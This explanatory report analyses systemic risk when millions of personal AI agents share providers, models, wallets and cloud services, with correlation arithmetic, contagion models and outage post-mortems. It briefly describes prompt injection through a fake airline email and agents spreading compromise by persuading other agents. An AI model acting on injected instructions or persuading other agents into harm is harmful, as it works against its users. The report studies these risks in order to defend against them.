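# Systemic risk when millions of personal AI agents run on one model provider

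## Personal agents and the components they share

A personal agent is an AI system that has access to one person's accounts and carries out tasks for them. It can read their mail, book travel, fill in forms, negotiate a bill and pay it. MK, in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, also distinguishes agents from chatbots, which only answer and leave the person to act. The person an agent acts for is its user, or its principal in law and economics. A counterparty is anyone or anything the agent deals with for the user, such as a shop, an airline, a bank or another agent. The provider is the company that trains or serves the model the agent runs on.

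Several large technology companies offered personal agents to the public in 2026. Agents that run on one company's model share components, so a fault in one component can spoil many users' trips on the same morning, whereas a human assistant who books the wrong flight spoils only one. The company that controls the components also gains some influence over all the trips. The severity of these risks depends partly on how many agents use the same provider. One provider could come to host most of them, but nothing about the market in December 2026 establishes that this will happen.

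### One task from request to payment

Suppose an airline cancels a flight the evening before departure, and the passenger has a personal agent. The example below mostly follows Muse, Meta's agent, because Meta (2026) described its design at some length. Other products differ in the details.

When the airline's email arrives, the passenger may write "get me to Lisbon by noon tomorrow", or the agent may react to the email unprompted, since Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can do the same because each has its own computer and browser in the cloud, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*. The provider's login service confirms who the user is. A routing service then sends the request to a particular version of the model on a server with spare capacity.

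The model receives one long text. It starts with the provider's standing instructions for how to behave in this product, followed by the user's stored preferences, the email and the request. The model then produces either a reply or a command for other software, such as a search for seats on flights to Lisbon that land before noon. A tool connector, the software that links the agent to an outside service, runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next command. This loop might run a dozen times for this request, as the agent finds the booking reference in the mail, checks the calendar, opens the airline's site, compares seats and fills in the form.

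Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in the cloud that serves one user. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve any action by Muse that reaches the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises the transfer. In *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, Constantin (2026) adds that Sentinel separates permission to read from permission to write, sets time limits on permissions, and lets low-risk steps through but stops consequential ones until the user agrees.

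To pay for purchases, Muse uses Link, a payment service from Stripe. According to Stripe, the user approves the total in the chat, and Link then either charges a saved payment method or, at businesses that don't accept Link, issues a virtual card that works only once, for that purchase. Muse never receives the underlying card details. An audit trail records what the agent did.

The approval step protects against a rogue purchase but is less effective against an upstream fault, because the passenger approves one of the flights the agent found and has no easy way to notice a better one it missed. The step also doesn't help when the service is down.

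### Who shares what

The task passed through six layers, and each has its own set of people who depend on it.

| Layer | Its part in the rebooking | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights: the learned numbers that make up the model | Turn the text so far into the next command | Every agent, and every other product, on the same model version |
| Standing instructions | Set when to ask the user, what to refuse, which sources to prefer | Users of one product |
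| Safety filters | Pass a command, block it or hold it for approval | Users of one product, sometimes of several products from one provider |
| Login and routing | Identify the user, unlock the airline account, choose a server and a model version | Users of one provider; with an outside password manager, users of rival brands too |
| Tool connectors | Reach the mail, the calendar, the browser and the payment service | Users of any brand that connects to the same service |
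| Data centre | Runs the rest | Every company with computing capacity there, possibly including the airline |

Agents sold under different brands can run on the same model, so counting brands is a poor way to count independent systems. Muse Spark, the model behind Muse, also powers Meta's chatbot, and *Life After Llama* reported that Meta would bring it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and sells access to it in its ChatGPT plans, to outside developers, and through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. An agent that another firm builds on GPT-6 Astra and brands as its own uses the same weights as OpenAI's products, with different standing instructions.

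Customers of one brand can also be running different models during a staged release. OpenAI, for example, gave Astra to a limited set of organisations before rolling it out to its paid plans. A flaw in the new version would then affect only some of the brand's customers.

Rival brands share more of their underlying components than their marketing suggests. Stripe's Link wallet handles payments for Muse and helps power them for Grok Bot and Instinct. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager or through 1Password, an independent one. Meta has promised 1Password support for Muse. A user who keeps a Muse and a Dot in case one fails may still rely on a single password vault and a single payment service for both.

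Safety filters can run as separate copies and still share a design, a distinction the table doesn't show. Each Muse user has a separate copy of Sentinel on a separate machine, and Meta designed the machines to keep out other users' agents, which should stop a problem on one machine from spreading to others. But all the copies have the same design, so an attacker who finds a way past one can try it on the others even if nothing spreads between machines. Some safeguards also cover more than one product. OpenAI lists confirmation policies and an automated review of risky commands for both ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex.

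The layers also fail in different ways. Customers can reach Astra through several clouds, so the loss of one data centre need not stop the model everywhere, but a defect in the weights would be present in all those clouds.

### The agents on offer in December 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. People can use it in its own app or through WhatsApp. Muse has the most informative user count. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on internal company data, reported that by 1 October more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way each week. Those figures cover the first few weeks of a heavily publicised product, so they may be a poor guide to how many people kept using it.

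OpenAI unveiled its personal agents, Dots, on 29 September. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling, travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. Dots run on OpenAI's own models. At first, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan had them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that starting small would show how people use it. On 2 December, the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, including the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* notes that they are on by default for business customers on the Enterprise plan.

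Google's personal agent is Gemini Spark, part of its Gemini family of AI products. In July, Google expanded access to subscribers of its AI Pro plan in the US and of its more expensive AI Ultra plan globally, except in the EEA, the UK, Switzerland and Nigeria (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). In October, it began to merge Spark into the main Gemini chat app (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). Apple has no comparable agent on the market yet, but its job listings suggest it is working on one built around Siri (Pandey, 2026, *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent*).

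OpenClaw, by contrast, is open-source software that people install on their own hardware or on a cheap rented server. A foundation maintains it, and its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, works in a similar way. Users pick the model, and those who run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) at home don't depend on a provider, but many people connect the software to a commercial model instead. *OpenAI Product Pulse*, a news digest and not a strong source, reports that Anthropic stopped letting OpenClaw use subscriptions to its Claude models on 4 April 2026, which affected 135,000 users, and that some of them moved to Kimi K2, a cheaper Chinese model. If that is right, one provider's decision affected all those self-hosted agents on the same day, and the remedy was to change models.

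Personal agents have far fewer users than chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across its products in September 2026, about 400 times the number of people then prompting Muse each week. The companies can offer agents to these users, but a forecast that already counts them as agent users would overstate present exposure by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can work out provider shares from these numbers. The Muse count measures weekly use, whereas plan eligibility for Dots and Spark shows only who could use them. Self-hosted agents don't report to any central body. Even a full set of counts by brand would miss the agents that other firms build on a provider's model, though a failure in the model's weights would affect those agents as well as the provider's own. A usable figure would have to count the active agents that depend on each layer separately, such as a particular model version,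 login service or payment wallet.

### What pushes towards one provider, and what pushes back

Scale is the most obvious force. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI computing infrastructure. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained that model on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at one site in Texas. Training costs the same however many people use the result. For example, a model that costs $1 billion to train costs $1,000 per user with a million users and $1 per user with a billion. A small provider can't match the lower cost unless someone else pays for the training.

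Distribution favours companies that already have an audience. WhatsApp users can write to Muse in an app they already have. Google is putting Spark where people already use Gemini, and Apple could do the same with Siri on every iPhone. Memory also favours existing agents, but its effect builds more slowly. Muse stores what a user has mentioned, including the dietary restrictions of friends who come to dinner. After a year of this, a rival that starts from nothing will do a worse job for a while, which makes switching harder.

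The forces against concentration are also fairly strong. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the same week that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. At least four companies can pay for frontier training, and three of them already have audiences in the hundreds of millions or more. Newcomers can avoid the cost of training altogether by using open-weight models, an exception to the arithmetic above. However, that supply depends on the companies that publish weights, and Meta, once the best-known of them in the West for its Llama models, did not release the weights of Muse Spark.

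This evidence suggests that a few large providers are likelier than one. That is somewhat reassuring, but less than it may seem, because competition between brands does little to reduce their reliance on a payment wallet or password manager they share. Many agents can also fail together without a monopoly. Muse alone had millions of weekly users within a month of its launch, all with one provider. A single provider running most agents at a time when people depend on them for things that matter remains hypothetical.

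### What makes a risk systemic

Systemic risk here means the risk that many parts of a system fail together and the system stops working. The idea comes from finance. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it from the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008, and cite a widely used definition by Kaufman and Scott that contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its components. They add that systemic harm can exceed the sum of the individual harms. In the example of the cancelled flight, if one agent fails to rebook, one traveller spends the night in an airport hotel. If a storm grounds a hundred flights and most passengers' agents fail together, those passengers all ring the airline, and people who never had an agent can't get through either.

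The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. It applies the term, and extra duties, to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes a model has such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A modest model below the threshold that ran fifty million personal agents would be a systemic risk in the financial sense, while a very powerful model with a few hundred users might qualify only under the Act. Hacker and colleagues also criticize the Act for focusing on the properties of one component, when research on finance is about how components interact. They think the EU's Digital Services Act does better because it takes reach into account, placing its heaviest obligations on platforms and search engines with at least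 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Their own scheme has one level for the failure of a single, widely adopted model, which is the main case here, and another for separate models that fail together because they were trained on similar data. The second possibility matters for any plan to reduce the risk by spreading users across providers, since models from different companies could still make the same mistakes.

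Common components can do harm through four channels. The simplest is an outage, in which the login service or the data centre goes down and no agent can rebook anything on the night of the storm. The second is an attack on a weakness that all the agents share. In prompt injection, for instance, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a fake airline email, so that the agent acts against its user. The third is similar decisions, which can do harm without a fault or an attacker. Every agent works as designed and picks the same 7 a.m. departure as the best option, and the seats are gone or the fare has doubled before most of the requests go through. The fourth is the provider's power, which fits the definition least well because nothing has to break. A company can change which airline millions of agents try first by editing one line of its standing instructions, and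 each passenger would see only a reasonable suggestion.

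## The arithmetic of correlated failure

Outages, attacks and agents' similar decisions do the most damage when they involve many agents at once. Correlation, written ρ, measures how much two agents' failures coincide beyond chance. At ρ = 0, one agent's failure makes another's no more likely, and at ρ = 1, either all agents fail or none does. Statisticians and bankers have long known that a small ρ matters far more in a large population than intuition suggests.

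### Why adding agents stops helping

Each agent scores 1 on a day when it fails and 0 on a day when it works, so the average score over N agents is the fraction that failed. Each score has a variance, σ², which is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and roughly measures how far a typical day is from the average. We assume every pair of agents has the same correlation, ρ.

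The variance of the total has two parts. Each of the N agents contributes its own σ², and each agent also contributes ρσ² for every other agent it could fail alongside, which makes N(N − 1) such contributions. Turning the total into an average divides the variance by N²:

Variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, because unrelated bad luck evens out over many agents. The second term stays about the same, because ten times as many agents make about a hundred times as many pairs, and the divisor N² also grows a hundredfold.

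In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to AI agents that trade in a market and call the second term a floor. For the seven models they tested, they estimated the floor at roughly half the variance of a single model. If each agent either fails, with probability p, or doesn't, σ² equals p(1 − p). The floor is then p(1 − p)ρ, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes in a discussion of majority votes among agents.

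Another way to express the same result is to ask how many independent agents would have an average as variable as this one. The answer is the effective number:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, take this formula from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish introduced it in 1965 for samples that come in clusters. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households, and the formula gives the size of the loss. For ten million agents it gives these values:

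| Correlation ρ | Effective number of independent agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 909,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 9,990 |
| 0.01 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | about 2 |

Among ten million agents, a correlation of one in a million would be very hard to detect by comparing any two of them, yet it reduces the effective number of independent agents by more than nine-tenths. The effective number also cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents. At ρ = 0.01, a thousand agents are equivalent to about 91 independent ones and ten million to about 100, so adding 9,999,000 agents raises the effective number by only about 9.

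Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar ceiling in experiments with teams of up to 30 agents. When copies of one model debated multiple-choice questions, the team's answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. The agents could read one another's answers, which most personal agents can't, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often personal agents would fail together.

### The same average with different tails

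If ten million agents each have a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day, and they fail independently, failures average 10,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 100. The daily total almost always falls between 9,700 and 10,300, so airlines and banks could staff their phone lines to handle the resulting calls.

If all ten million agents instead depend on one component that fails with the same daily chance of 0.001, and nothing else goes wrong, the average is still 10,000 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 316,000. On average, all ten million people have a problem on one day in 1,000, and nobody has one on the other 999.

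Individual users can't notice the difference, because each loses the agent for one day in a thousand under either arrangement. Nobody therefore has a selfish reason to pay extra for the one with the milder worst day. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) discusses a similar conflict between individual and systemic risk as a problem for financial regulators.

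A good track record is also weak evidence here. A component that fails one day in a thousand has about a 69% chance of getting through a year without failing. Its provider could truthfully report a perfect year, but that would not make the worst day any less severe when it came.

Banks have faced the same trade-off since they began moving their computing from their own data centres to a few cloud companies. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, the move "lowers volatility and fattens the tails", meaning that small failures become less common, while large ones become rarer but more damaging. "Volatility" here means frequent small trouble. Statistical variance rises in the example above, because one day of massive failure outweighs all the quiet days.

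Correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst day is, however. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models ρ as the probability that all the agents share one outcome; otherwise, each has its own. With ρ = 0.01 and p = 0.001, the ten million agents share an outcome on one day in a hundred, and on one in a thousand of those days that outcome is failure. They would all fail together about once in 270 years.

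The same ρ can also come from a different pattern. Suppose that on about one day in eleven some event gives every agent a 1.1% chance of failing, and that no agents fail on other days. Around 110,000 agents then fail on each bad day. Both patterns have a daily average of 10,000 failures, a correlation of 0.01 and an effective number of about 100. But the worst day in the earlier pattern is roughly ninety times as bad, so an insurer who knew only the correlation could not tell which risk it was covering.

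### Splitting users between providers

Most of the correlation in the outage case comes from agents that share a provider, so provider shares give a more practical version of the formula. Let each provider fail independently with chance p and take all its agents down when it does. If s is a provider's share of all agents, then

Variance of the fraction down = p(1 − p) × (sum of s² over all providers)

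Competition authorities measure market concentration with the same sum of squared shares, called the Herfindahl index. It equals 1 for a single provider and 0.25 for four equal ones. The index is higher when shares are unequal. If one of four providers has 70% of agents and the other three have 10% each, it is 0.52, about the same as for two equal providers.

With a daily failure chance of 0.1% per provider, the two simple cases compare as follows:

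| | One provider | Four equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| Average fraction of agents down | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of that fraction | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Chance that at least one provider is down | 0.1% | about 0.4% |
| Chance that every agent is down | 0.1% | one in a trillion |

Splitting the market among four providers makes failures about four times as frequent and a quarter of the size, so it doesn't reduce the average amount of failure. For some tasks, this is worse than having one provider. If four friends' agents have to agree on a restaurant and each friend uses a different provider, the plan fails whenever any of the four is down, which is about four times as often as if they all used the same one.

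The one-in-a-trillion figure is not credible, because it comes from multiplying four small chances together. That is valid only if the providers fail independently, and agents from rival brands can share a payment wallet, a password manager or a data centre. If there are m equal providers and the correlation between the failures of any two is r, the sum of squares becomes (1 − r)/m + r. This is the same formula as for agents, with providers in their place, and it cannot fall below r however many providers there are. At r = 0.3, going from one provider to four cuts the variance by about half, compared with three-quarters if failures were independent. Going from four to forty cuts the remaining variance by only a third.

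Providers' actual shares of the personal-agent market are unknown. For AI models in general, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. If the three split that 80% equally, the sum of the squared market shares of all providers would be between 0.21 and 0.25, depending on how the other 20% was divided. Four or five providers with equal shares would give about the same sum.

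*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also gives two reasons why the failure of one provider might not take down everything built on it. Providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and most developers keep a "hot backup", a connection to a second provider that is ready to take over. In the formula, a provider with two independent model families counts as two smaller providers. That works for a defect in one model's weights but not for a login failure, since both families would normally share a login. Hot backups should help most with agents that outside firms build on someone else's model. They help less with a Muse or a Dot, which run on their makers' own models.

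### If the large provider fails less often

The comparison so far assumed that every company has the same failure rate, which is unfair to the single provider. A large company can spread the cost of good security and skilled engineers over many customers, and VoxEU's column accepts that cloud companies are more secure than a typical bank's own data centre. Whether that extra reliability makes up for the risk of concentration depends on how damage grows with the number of agents that fail.

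Suppose first that harm is proportional to the number of agents that fail. Expected harm then depends only on the average fraction of agents down, which equals p however the market is divided, so concentration carries no penalty. A single provider that fails on 0.1% of days does less harm on average than four providers that each fail on 0.11% of days.

Suppose instead that damage grows with the square of the fraction of agents that are down. If one provider serves every agent and has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, each failure does one unit of damage, and the expected damage is 0.001 units a day. When one of four equal providers fails, it does (1/4)² = 1/16 of a unit. If each has a daily chance p of failing, the expected damage is about 4 × p × 1/16 = p/4 a day, ignoring the rare days when two or more fail together. This equals 0.001 when p = 0.4%, so each of the four can fail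 about four times as often as the single provider before the expected damage is greater. With ten equal providers, each can fail about ten times as often.

Society may also be able to cope with outages only up to a certain size. If serious harm begins only when at least half of all agents are down, four independent providers could each fail on about 1.3% of days, thirteen times as often as a single provider that fails on 0.1%, and serious harm would be no more frequent.

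The proportional rule fits losses that stay with each user. If an agent doesn't renew a library book, its owner pays a small fine, however many other people are fined. Most errands that people gave their agents in 2026 were probably of this kind, and users were few enough that a bank or an airline could probably have served them all by phone. The square fits harm that gets worse for each person as more people suffer it. For example, the wait in a telephone queue lengthens with the number of callers, so total waiting time grows roughly with the square of that number. A threshold fits a fallback with a fixed capacity, such as an airport hotel with 300 beds.

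Some losses favour concentration even more strongly than proportional losses do. If every incident carries a fixed cost whatever its size, such as the cost of an inquiry or an emergency switch to manual procedures, four providers will have about four times as many incidents as one, and about four times the total fixed cost.

In *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021) of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, use real outage data to model 20 firms that settle trades through a clearing house. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and makes sure both get paid. Under the model's threshold rule, a systemic event occurs when at least three firms are out of action at the same time. In one scenario each firm runs its own computers, and in another the firms rent from a handful of cloud companies.

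In the data, the cloud failed less often than firms' own systems but took longer to repair. In any given hour, a working cloud service had a 0.056% chance of going down, against 0.18% for a firm's own system. A cloud outage had a 24% chance of ending within the next hour, against 78% for an outage of a firm's own system. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so both were out of service about 0.23% of the time on average.

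Although average downtime was similar, outages in which three firms were down together for at least two hours were around a thousand times more likely with the cloud than with the firms' own computers. Firms with their own computers go down together only when separate failures happen to overlap, whereas a single failure at a shared cloud company can take down all three. In the model, giving each firm a backup with a second cloud company reduced the risk to about the same level as using their own computers.

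Asensio and colleagues explain why the thousandfold figure is too high, although the direction of the result is more certain than its size. They assumed that firms with their own systems fail independently, but a single attack or fault could hit several of them. They also assumed that a cloud outage takes down every customer, though some outages are local. Their outage data were limited, with clearing houses representing the firms and Google Cloud representing all cloud companies. The finding that backup works also depends on cloud companies failing independently.

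In their model, the length of an outage can also matter more than how often outages happen. When they counted only outages of eight hours or more as systemic and set a less demanding safety target, doubling the speed of repair met the target but halving the number of outages did not. Tasks given to personal agents have similar deadlines. For example, a passenger whose flight leaves tomorrow can do without an agent for an hour but not overnight.

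Firms may not buy the backup even when it would help the whole system, because most of the benefit goes to others. Personal users have the same weak incentive and less money to spend.

### Common shocks and contagion in a fleet of agents

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) extend this arithmetic to spreading and irreversible harm in their preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but the views in the monograph are their own. They call a population of agents a fleet.

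Expected shortfall is an alternative to the variance that averages the outcomes over some worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Its value differs between the two patterns that had the same correlation. Over the worst one day in 10,000, the pattern in which all ten million agents occasionally fail together averages about a million failures a day, and the pattern with frequent medium-sized events averages about 110,000.

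Their first theorem concerns a common shock, a single event that affects every agent sharing some component. Each agent's harm is the sum of a private part, which is independent of everyone else's and averages μ, and a shared part, which is M if the shock occurs and zero otherwise. The shock has probability p_sys. As the fleet grows, the private parts average out, and the expected shortfall of the average harm settles at

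M × p_sys / (worst share) + μ

provided the shock is no likelier than the worst share. In Nagaraj and Lee's example M is 1, μ is 0.15, the shock has a 3% chance and the worst share is 5%. Shocks then make up three-fifths of the worst cases, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, while the plain average harm is only 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Their simulation gave 0.752 for a fleet of 2,048 agents. Without the shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

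The second theorem deals with contagion, where one compromised agent can compromise others. For example, a personal agent might read a poisoned email and forward it to its user's contacts. Each agent is linked at random to an average of c others, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. On average, it directly compromises β = cq other agents.

An outbreak stops after a few agents, however large the fleet, if each affected agent passes the problem to fewer than one other on average (β < 1). If β is above 1, an outbreak can spread to a fixed fraction S of the fleet, where S solves S = 1 − e^(−βS). An agent that writes to 20 others, with a 4% chance of passing the problem to each, has a β of 0.8. If that chance rises to 10%, β is 2 and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents. Dividing that fleet into four equal groups with no links between them limits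 an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20% of the fleet, but an attacker who starts one in each group can still reach about 80%.

A compromised agent may spread a problem without any technical flaw, by persuading another agent with a plausible request. Nagaraj and Lee add this route to spread through technical links. If β is 0.8 through technical links and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet, even though a check of the technical links alone would find nothing wrong. The addition is valid only if a persuaded agent can spread the problem by both routes. If it can spread the problem only by persuasion, the larger of the two numbers determines whether an outbreak can occur, and this fleet would be safe.

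Running agents on different models may not be enough to prevent correlated failure. Agents that share no model can still behave alike if they copy one another more in a crisis than in normal times, because the copying itself becomes a common factor. The mathematics holds, but nobody has yet tested whether agents do copy more in a crisis, and Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture. The effect would matter mainly for agents that read one another's output or negotiate with one another.

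Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers in these examples to make the results visible and did not estimate them from any deployment. When a simulation matches a formula, it confirms the algebra but not that real agents behave that way. The chance of a common shock is the hardest number to estimate, since a fleet may have had only one or none. Overall failure data also don't show why agents failed together. They may share a weakness, infect one another or copy one another, and each cause needs a different remedy.

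### Whether only prevention works

The third theorem covers irreversible harm, such as a payment that nobody can recall. Some fraction g of the fleet is exposed to the common shock. On a normal day any agent takes the harmful action with a small chance, φ₀, and when the shock occurs the exposed agents take it with a larger chance, φ. Prevention, meaning controls that take away the agent's ability to do the harm, removes a fraction c₃ of the increase. With the harm of one such action set to 1, the floor for a very large fleet is

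φ₀ + g(φ − φ₀)(1 − c₃) × p_sys / (worst share)

Nagaraj and Lee set φ₀ to 0.01 and φ to 0.5, and keep the 3% shock and the 5% worst share. With every agent exposed and no prevention, the floor is 0.304. Neither fleet size nor detection appears in the formula. From this and similar results, they conclude that only structural measures taken in advance, not monitoring, can remove the systemic part of the risk.

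The assumptions behind "only prevention works" also allow a second remedy, because lowering g helps exactly as much as raising c₃. If half the agents moved to a model that the shock didn't affect, the floor would drop from 0.304 to 0.157, with no new restriction on what any agent may do. Where agents can persuade one another to take harmful actions, limiting who may contact whom is a third remedy.

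The claim about detection depends on the theorem's assumption that detection acts only after the irreversible action, when it is useless by definition. In their analysis of a single agent, Nagaraj and Lee accept that the result weakens if a reviewer can block the action in time. If review stops a fraction q of such actions, the bound is multiplied by 1 − q, and review can partly replace prevention. They describe the strict version as a claim about how a particular system arranges its controls, which that system's designers have to defend case by case.

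Personal agents already have controls that can stop a mistake before it takes effect, such as Muse's Sentinel and the user's approval of each purchase. If such checks stopped 90% of irreversible mistakes on every kind of day, and the same reduction applied to a fleet, the floor of 0.304 would fall to about 0.03. The disagreement is partly about what "prevention" means, because Nagaraj and Lee count a mandatory human sign-off as prevention in their hospital example. Under that definition the slogan still holds, but it covers adding approval steps as well as taking abilities away from agents.

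Whether the checks still work on the day of the shock matters more, because all the copies of Sentinel share a design. If the 90% success rate held on normal days but fell to zero during the shock, the floor would be about 0.30, almost the same as with no checks.

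## Simultaneous outages

Nagaraj and Lee had to invent the probabilities for their common shocks, but outages of shared services happen often enough to study directly. After a large outage, the operator usually publishes a post-mortem, an account of what broke and how engineers repaired it. Three of the most detailed come from CrowdStrike, which makes security software; Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing; and Cloudflare, which carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Personal agents aren't the main business of any of these companies, but OpenAI's accounts of its own outages describe many of the same steps.

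### One file sent to every machine

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of attack. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution covered the small data files that the sensor uses to detect new attack techniques.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files to Windows computers, and the computers that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition behind the file, which had 21 fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Every earlier file of this type, and every test, had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value.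 The new file had a real condition there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st value, ran past the end of its list into other memory and failed. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic validator had approved the file because it, too, was written to expect 21 values.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were offline throughout those 78 minutes were unaffected. Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, and only on 29 July could CrowdStrike report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

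Microsoft counted about 8.5 million devices affected by the CrowdStrike update, or under 1% of all Windows devices according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The update still disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and healthcare, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). The damage was so large because of who owned the devices. A provider's share of the agent market would be a weak measure of risk for the same reason, since it counts an agent that orders groceries the same as one that manages someone's prescriptions.

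A faulty file also caused Cloudflare's failure on 18 November 2025. Many websites use Cloudflare to block bots, and its software scores how likely each request is to come from one. The file lists the traits that the scoring model looks at, and Cloudflare rebuilds it every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network. That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, which made the query that builds the list return duplicate entries and more than doubled the list's length (Cloudflare, 2025). The new list exceeded the 200-trait limit of the software on each machine, so the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages from 11:20 UTC.

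Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, which normally limits the damage from a mistake, but a bad list built on any updated part of the database still went to the whole network. The list was rebuilt every five minutes, sometimes from an updated part and sometimes not, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down at about the same time by coincidence, and this made an attack look more likely. Engineers put an old copy of the list in place, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Everything was working by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

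Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. An operator can easily miss this kind of failure because no error appears.

Both companies had good reason to send these files out quickly, because attackers change their methods quickly. A provider that discovers a new prompt-injection attack will want to update the safety filter on all its agents within the hour. Releasing the update in stages would catch a bad filter sooner but leave most users exposed to the attack for longer.

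### One missing address

The AWS failure of October 2025 started with an empty DNS entry for DynamoDB, a database that AWS rents to customers and uses inside many of its own services. DNS is the internet's system for turning names into addresses, and programs use it to find DynamoDB. In AWS's Northern Virginia region, one automated system writes lists of DynamoDB's current addresses, and three copies of a second system install them in DNS. The copies run independently at separate sites so that updates continue if one fails.

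Late on 19 October, one of the copies was running unusually slowly. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. The slow copy checked that its list was newer than the one in use, which was true at the time.
2. Before it had finished, a faster copy installed a much newer list.
3. The slow copy, whose check was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its old one.
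4. The faster copy then deleted old lists as routine cleaning, including the one that had just come back into use.

DynamoDB had no address in the region from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion also prevented all three copies from installing a new list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. The three copies protected AWS against the loss of one, but this fault came from an interaction between two working copies.

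The failure then spread to services that relied on DynamoDB, sometimes in ways few customers could have known about. Virtual computers already running kept running, but AWS couldn't start new ones because the system that manages its physical servers stores its records in DynamoDB. Callers to companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, who logged in with one common type of account had trouble in every region of the world because Redshift looked up those accounts in Northern Virginia.

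AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but for almost three hours many customers still couldn't use it to report a problem. After the switch, the system that holds account details gave the site incorrect responses, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to keep working if the account system didn't respond, but not if it responded incorrectly.

Someone with two personal agents is less able than an AWS customer to find dependencies like these. The user may know that both agents rely on the same payment wallet, but can't see which region's database the wallet needs to confirm a login.

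### Why repairs outlasted the faults

In all three cases, customers still had problems for hours or days after operators had removed the original fault.

| | Time to remove the fault | Time to restore service |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 1 hour 18 minutes | up to 11 days, for about 99% of sensors |
| AWS, October 2025 | 2 hours 37 minutes | 14 hours 32 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |

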